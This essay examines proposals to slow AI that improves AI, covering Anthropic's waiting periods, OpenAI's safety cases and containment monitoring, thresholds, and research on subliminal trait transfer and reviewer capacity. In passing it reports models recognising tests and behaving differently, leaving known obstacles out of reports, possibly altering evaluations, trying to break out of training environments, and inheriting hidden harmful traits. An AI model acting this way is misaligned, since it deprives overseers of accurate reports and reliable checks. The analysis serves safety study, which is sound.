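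At the end of November he followed this with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the law's five principles. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, using it internally, or releasing it. They would have to accept outside testing and embedded evaluators. Authorities could block a model if its safeguards were inadequate for the danger it posed. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.

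Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of this wait, during which staff may use the new model for safety and security research but not to make its successor more capable. Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, or later if its safeguards are not ready. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

Burtsev's model, in which gains multiply at most once per development cycle, gives a rough estimate of how much a wait could slow those gains. With a ratio of 1.2 and six-month cycles, a 90-day wait in every cycle would extend the doubling time from about 23 months to about 34, and a 14-day wait would extend it to less than 25. If cycles had already shortened to a month, the 90-day wait would roughly quadruple the doubling time, from just under four months to about 15. The actual delay would probably be smaller, since researchers can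 keep working with the previous model while they wait.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports most of these ideas but doubts they would bind a company that wanted to avoid them, since it could satisfy the law with one risk assessment and rely on another internally. He also thinks evaluators have received less than the phrase "employee-like access" implied, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. METR had run into the same problem when Anthropic redacted its report.

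### Safety cases and common limits

OpenAI has put more emphasis on what a company should be able to show before it proceeds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in safety-critical industries have long written safety cases, which normally break one main claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each.

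For a training run, the main claim might be that the run will cause no serious harm before it ends. Several of OpenAI's existing precautions could serve as evidence:

- **The model cannot reach outside systems.** OpenAI's strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the training environment so that staff can find the gaps.
- **Someone will notice if it tries.** Automated monitors examine its activity and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes.
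- **Someone will stop it in time.** Staff must pause the affected work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI described the testing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and Help Net Security reported the rules on alerts in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

A safety case for training is difficult to make because the model does not exist yet, so its developers have to argue from smaller runs and earlier models. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs. But the evidence is weakest for things a successor may do that no smaller model could.

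OpenAI published guidelines for such training on 29 September, covering only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitting that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. The company's advisory group may examine these decisions, with oversight from a board committee. Amodei's proposed law would also require outsiders to test the models.

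Pachocki has also proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they could monitor their models better. He would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on the logarithm of perplexity, and important abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be, so developers would have to choose a limit without knowing exactly which abilities would appear beyond it.

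InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman extended the idea to systems far more capable than people. They want society to decide how far such systems may exceed human ability, and companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They did not specify who would enforce this. Outsiders cannot currently verify OpenAI's perplexity scores, because the company calculates them with private code.

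### What the companies' thresholds require

Both companies already had thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which its policy ties to a doubling of the pace. In an amended filing for its share offering, the company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. METR reported a few days later that Anthropic's pace of progress had probably already doubled, and that AI was likely the main cause. Anthropic had also warned in its prospectus that capabilities might advance faster than safety measures, and that it measured the acceleration largely through "lagging indicators", according to Mint's *Anthropic warns of ‘catastrophic threat to humanity’*. If it relies on such indicators, the company may not learn that it has crossed the threshold until some time later.

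Reaching it does not automatically stop training. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review. Earlier versions specified the safeguards required at each capability level and, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported then, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An Anthropic employee argued in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the old commitments had never been as firm as they seemed, because the company had always reserved the right to revise them if other developers did not make similar ones.

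OpenAI's thresholds apply to a model's abilities. In its April 2025 framework, a model reached the "High" level for self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, with 2024 as the baseline. "Critical" meant fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

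OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required adequate safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for those with Critical capability. If a model reached the Critical level in self-improvement, OpenAI also had to halt further development until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a High rating for self-improvement. In his review of the system card, Mowshowitz lists the five tests that OpenAI used. The model had to:

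- find out why real research experiments had failed
- write faster kernels for an OpenAI chip
- train a small language model to a set accuracy in less time
- improve an existing model within a fixed budget
- build models for data competitions

OpenAI expanded its monitoring and strengthened containment for internal work, then released the model. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below the threshold.

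A company can reach a threshold for how useful a model is without reaching one for the pace of progress, and vice versa. If chips for experiments are scarce, a model might be as useful as a good engineer while overall progress hardly speeds up. Thousands of copies of a less capable model might double the pace of a company that has plenty of chips and many tasks that are easy to check.

### Weak and strong recursion

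Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, thinks people alarmed by METR's report are confusing two processes. Writing in a personal capacity in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he calls the first "weak recursion", in which a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron to produce iron, and railways carried the materials for more track. He considers this normal in the history of technology. In "strong recursion", which as far as anyone knows has never happened, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself.

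METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks. Ball suspects that human researchers usually specified those tasks, working towards goals set by managers. He also argues that METR ruled out only one kind of computing power as the cause. Companies have bought far more computing power to run AI assistants, which write code, design experiments and generate training data. On this view, Anthropic's progress is limited by how much money its investors will provide. Ball sees almost no evidence of strong recursion at either company.

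He thinks giving AI control over its own development would be wrong, and he supports laws against it. He also wants embedded evaluators, audits and public reports of serious incidents. But he opposes a ban on using AI to build better AI. A system that can design dangerous chemicals may also design useful materials, and one that finds software flaws can help people repair them. Safety researchers also depend on AI for monitoring, security and studying how models work.

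Ball's distinction is useful for deciding whether people are still in control, but less useful for predicting how fast AI will improve. In the growth models, gains can compound even when people direct every round, as long as each round makes the next sufficiently more productive. Ball accepts that weak recursion could bring faster progress than ever before within about a year. A company can also move gradually from one kind of recursion to the other as staff delegate more decisions, so it may be hard to tell when the change happened.

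His objection also applies only partly to Amodei's proposal. A wait of 60 to 90 days would restrict what developers could do with a new model, but it wouldn't prevent them from using AI in research.

### The costs of waiting, and who benefits

Delay has costs even if nobody else takes advantage of it. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A delay is worthwhile if

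(reduction in the chance of catastrophe) × (loss from catastrophe) > (length of delay) × (benefits lost per year).

If a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 100 years of benefits, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Neither Amodei nor Ball has measured how large the reduction would be. Amodei expects it to be large, but by Ball's argument it could be small, because slower progress might also deprive safety researchers of better tools.

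Competition makes it harder for a company to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two laboratories values the outcomes as follows: 3 if it races while the other slows down, 2 if both slow down, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows down alone. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race. The problem changes if each can verify what the other is doing and promise to slow down only while the other does too. This is why Amodei put evaluators first. OpenAI has complained that it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

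Governments have a similar problem, and by 1998 Good had come to believe that international competition would make the machines impossible to stop. Amodei opposes a complete halt partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Donald Trump, who rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described the September proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China. China's leaders would have an obvious reason to reject a plan that needs their cooperation but is also meant to keep China behind.

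Other critics think the warnings serve the companies that issue them. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda" meant to slow its rivals, which the company rejects, according to Fortune (2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote that AI companies were "all jumping on the ‘recursive self-improvement’ hype train". It also reports that some sceptics see such warnings as a business strategy. Amodei's essays also appeared shortly before and after Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, a figure given in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

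Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, drew on years of judging corporate claims to conclude that Amodei and Clark were sincere. They could be sincere and still benefit from a rule, so its details are better evidence than their motives. A waiting period delays every company it covers equally, so the leader stays ahead, while a common ceiling on capability lets the others catch up as the leader waits. Audits take a larger share of a small company's budget than of a large one's, though Amodei's principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

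In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to make AI that improves AI. But a few weeks later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next pretraining run. This is some evidence that the company will give something up for safety, though the delay was only six weeks, and Anthropic has not published what it gave up.

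### How strong the feedback is

Amodei's old question about what anyone would do with the extra time applies to all these proposals. A delay helps only if people use it to learn something they need to know. They need to find out how strongly each model speeds up work on the next, whether scorers measure what people want, whether models pass on unwanted traits, and whether people can still check the work.

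In June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is consistent with that, since it would put the feedback just short of sustaining itself. OpenAI's account of its progress gives another reason for doubt, because Pachocki attributed the sharp improvement in its pretraining during 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation. But he also thought AI might produce a rapid series of fundamental advances as early as 2027. If he is right, estimates based on the past year could soon be badly out of date.

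Waiting periods would let companies run a randomised trial in which some teams start capability research with a new model before others. Repeating the trial over several model generations would show whether the effect of earlier access was growing.

A longer wait lets a company detect a productivity gain with fewer teams. Suppose a new model makes research 15 per cent more productive, which is the rough threshold for a one-point gain on the capability index, and a team's weekly output has a standard deviation of 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain at the usual level of statistical significance, the company would need nearly 90 teams in each group with a two-week wait, or about 14 with a 90-day wait. This assumes that weekly results are independent and that the company can measure research output, which is hard when it may take months to tell whether an idea is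 good.

The trial could conflict with the purpose of the wait, because a company could not give some teams early access to a model it considered unsafe for such work. It could run the comparison after the compulsory period ended, but half of its researchers would then have to wait longer.

### Whether scores measure what people want

When developers have no reference to compare a change with, they rely on its score, and errors in that score matter more when they select changes repeatedly.

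Suppose the true values of proposed changes and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The developers keep the change with the highest score.

| Proposed changes | Average score of the winner | Its average true value | Average true value of the best change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

In both rows, half of the winner's apparent gain is error. Searching more widely still helps here, although the gap between the measured gain and the true gain grows. But if a few changes exploit a serious flaw in the scorer, a wider search can make the result worse, because it is more likely to find one of those changes, which may have no value at all.

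Developers can test a scorer by re-evaluating changes it rated highly with a slower, independent method that the search has never used. If the independent results stop rising while the score keeps rising, the loop has begun to exploit the scorer. A-Evolve-Training detected such a gap by checking a public leaderboard. A company has to keep creating new checks, because developers will eventually choose changes that do well on any check they consult often enough.

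The current tests that are easiest to trust tend to measure speed and accuracy, while some of the least reliable measure safety. OpenAI's kernel test defines success clearly, since a program must run faster and produce the same output. A test of whether a model will act safely in a new situation is much less reliable, partly because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic told investors that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

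Even a perfect check of this kind would not solve Minsky's problem of ambiguous goals, which arises, for example, when researchers disagree about how often an assistant should question its instructions.

### What a successor inherits

AI systems increasingly write training data for later ones, and might pass on traits that nobody can see in that data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*.

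1. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before training. Lists from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. The researchers found similar results with other animals, and when the teacher wrote code or solved mathematics problems.

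A harmful trait could pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained another teacher on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. A student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of ordinary teachers.

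The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A very simple model shows why. Let a model's output for input x be w·x, where w is its list of adjustable numbers. Teacher and student both start from w₀, and the teacher's trait changes its numbers to w₀ + d. If the student learns to imitate the teacher on some input x, one small training step changes its numbers by

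η(d·x)x,

where η is the step size. The part of this step that lies along d is proportional to

d·[η(d·x)x] = η(d·x)²,

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input at all therefore moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it is, even when x has nothing to do with owls. If the student starts somewhere else, the step may go either way. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for neural networks, covering one sufficiently small step from a shared starting point.

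Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that much of the effect came from the small proportion of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. The effect mostly disappeared when they left those tokens out of training, and even rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. Accidental transfer therefore looks easier to prevent than it first seemed. But the researchers knew which preferences to compare, whereas a company may need to detect a trait it has never thought of.

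These experiments apply most directly when a company produces several models from one base model, as companies often do. Data from one of those models could affect another, as it did in the experiments. A successor that starts from new random weights should be much less exposed to this hidden effect, but it can still learn faults that are visible in its training data, such as a habit of claiming success too early. A trait that raises scores could also survive many generations because developers keep selecting the models that have it.

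Developers could adapt Wheeler's test for compilers to check whether a model inherited an unwanted trait from its predecessor. They would train two copies of the same base model for the same tasks, one on data from the predecessor and the other on data from an unrelated model. If the trait appeared only in the first copy, it probably came through the predecessor's data. Unlike two builds of a compiler, the two models would never match exactly, so developers would have to decide which differences mattered and repeat the training enough times to rule out chance.

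In describing the risks of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI says a model could generate unsuitable training data. In its September guidelines, it recommends cleaning datasets with AI agents and manual review, and Anthropic is re-examining its own pretraining data. Such work can remove visibly bad examples, but in the owl experiment, a person could have read every list of numbers without finding anything to remove.

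### Whether people can still review the work

Reviewers can fail because they don't have enough time or because they don't understand what they are reading. The effect of too little time is easier to calculate. Suppose a team writes 5,000 lines of code a day, reads all of them and catches 60 per cent of the faults. AI then increases its output to 40,000 lines, the eightfold rise Anthropic reported. If the reviewers still read 5,000 lines, chosen at random, they catch 60 per cent of the faults in an eighth of the code, or 7.5 per cent of all the faults.

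Real teams would do better than this. They can concentrate on the riskiest code and let tests catch simple faults, as the developers of the Bun port did. Researchers have fewer such aids. According to OpenAI, a model might alter an evaluation or describe an experiment misleadingly in a contribution that looks like ordinary work. OpenAI also found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, so their reports are a poorer substitute for checking the work.

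Companies can measure how well their reviewers find faults by planting some in the work. If they plant 50 and the reviewers find 30, the detection rate is 60 per cent. If the reviewers also find 12 real faults, there were probably about 20, of which eight remain. A company could repeat this test as AI output grows to see when its reviewers begin to fall behind, and slow the work until they recover. The estimate is reliable only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

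A shortage of time might also lead companies to use more AI reviewers. OpenAI already has automated investigators examine alerts, and expects models to do most of its security work soon. Its monitoring adds a manageable amount, an estimated 20 per cent, to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. But reviewers built from the same model that produced the work may miss the same faults it missed. Planting faults would also test for this, particularly if people or an unrelated model devised them.

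More time will not help if the work is beyond people's understanding. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system whose aims matched human intentions could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded human understanding. Ball likewise wants people to control AI development "not just in name but in actual fact". A company could test its researchers' understanding by asking them to predict, before an experiment, what an AI-designed change would do and when it would fail. If their predictions were no better than those of colleagues who had not seen the design, their approval would add little to the test results. Even good predictions would cover only the failures someone had thought to ask about.
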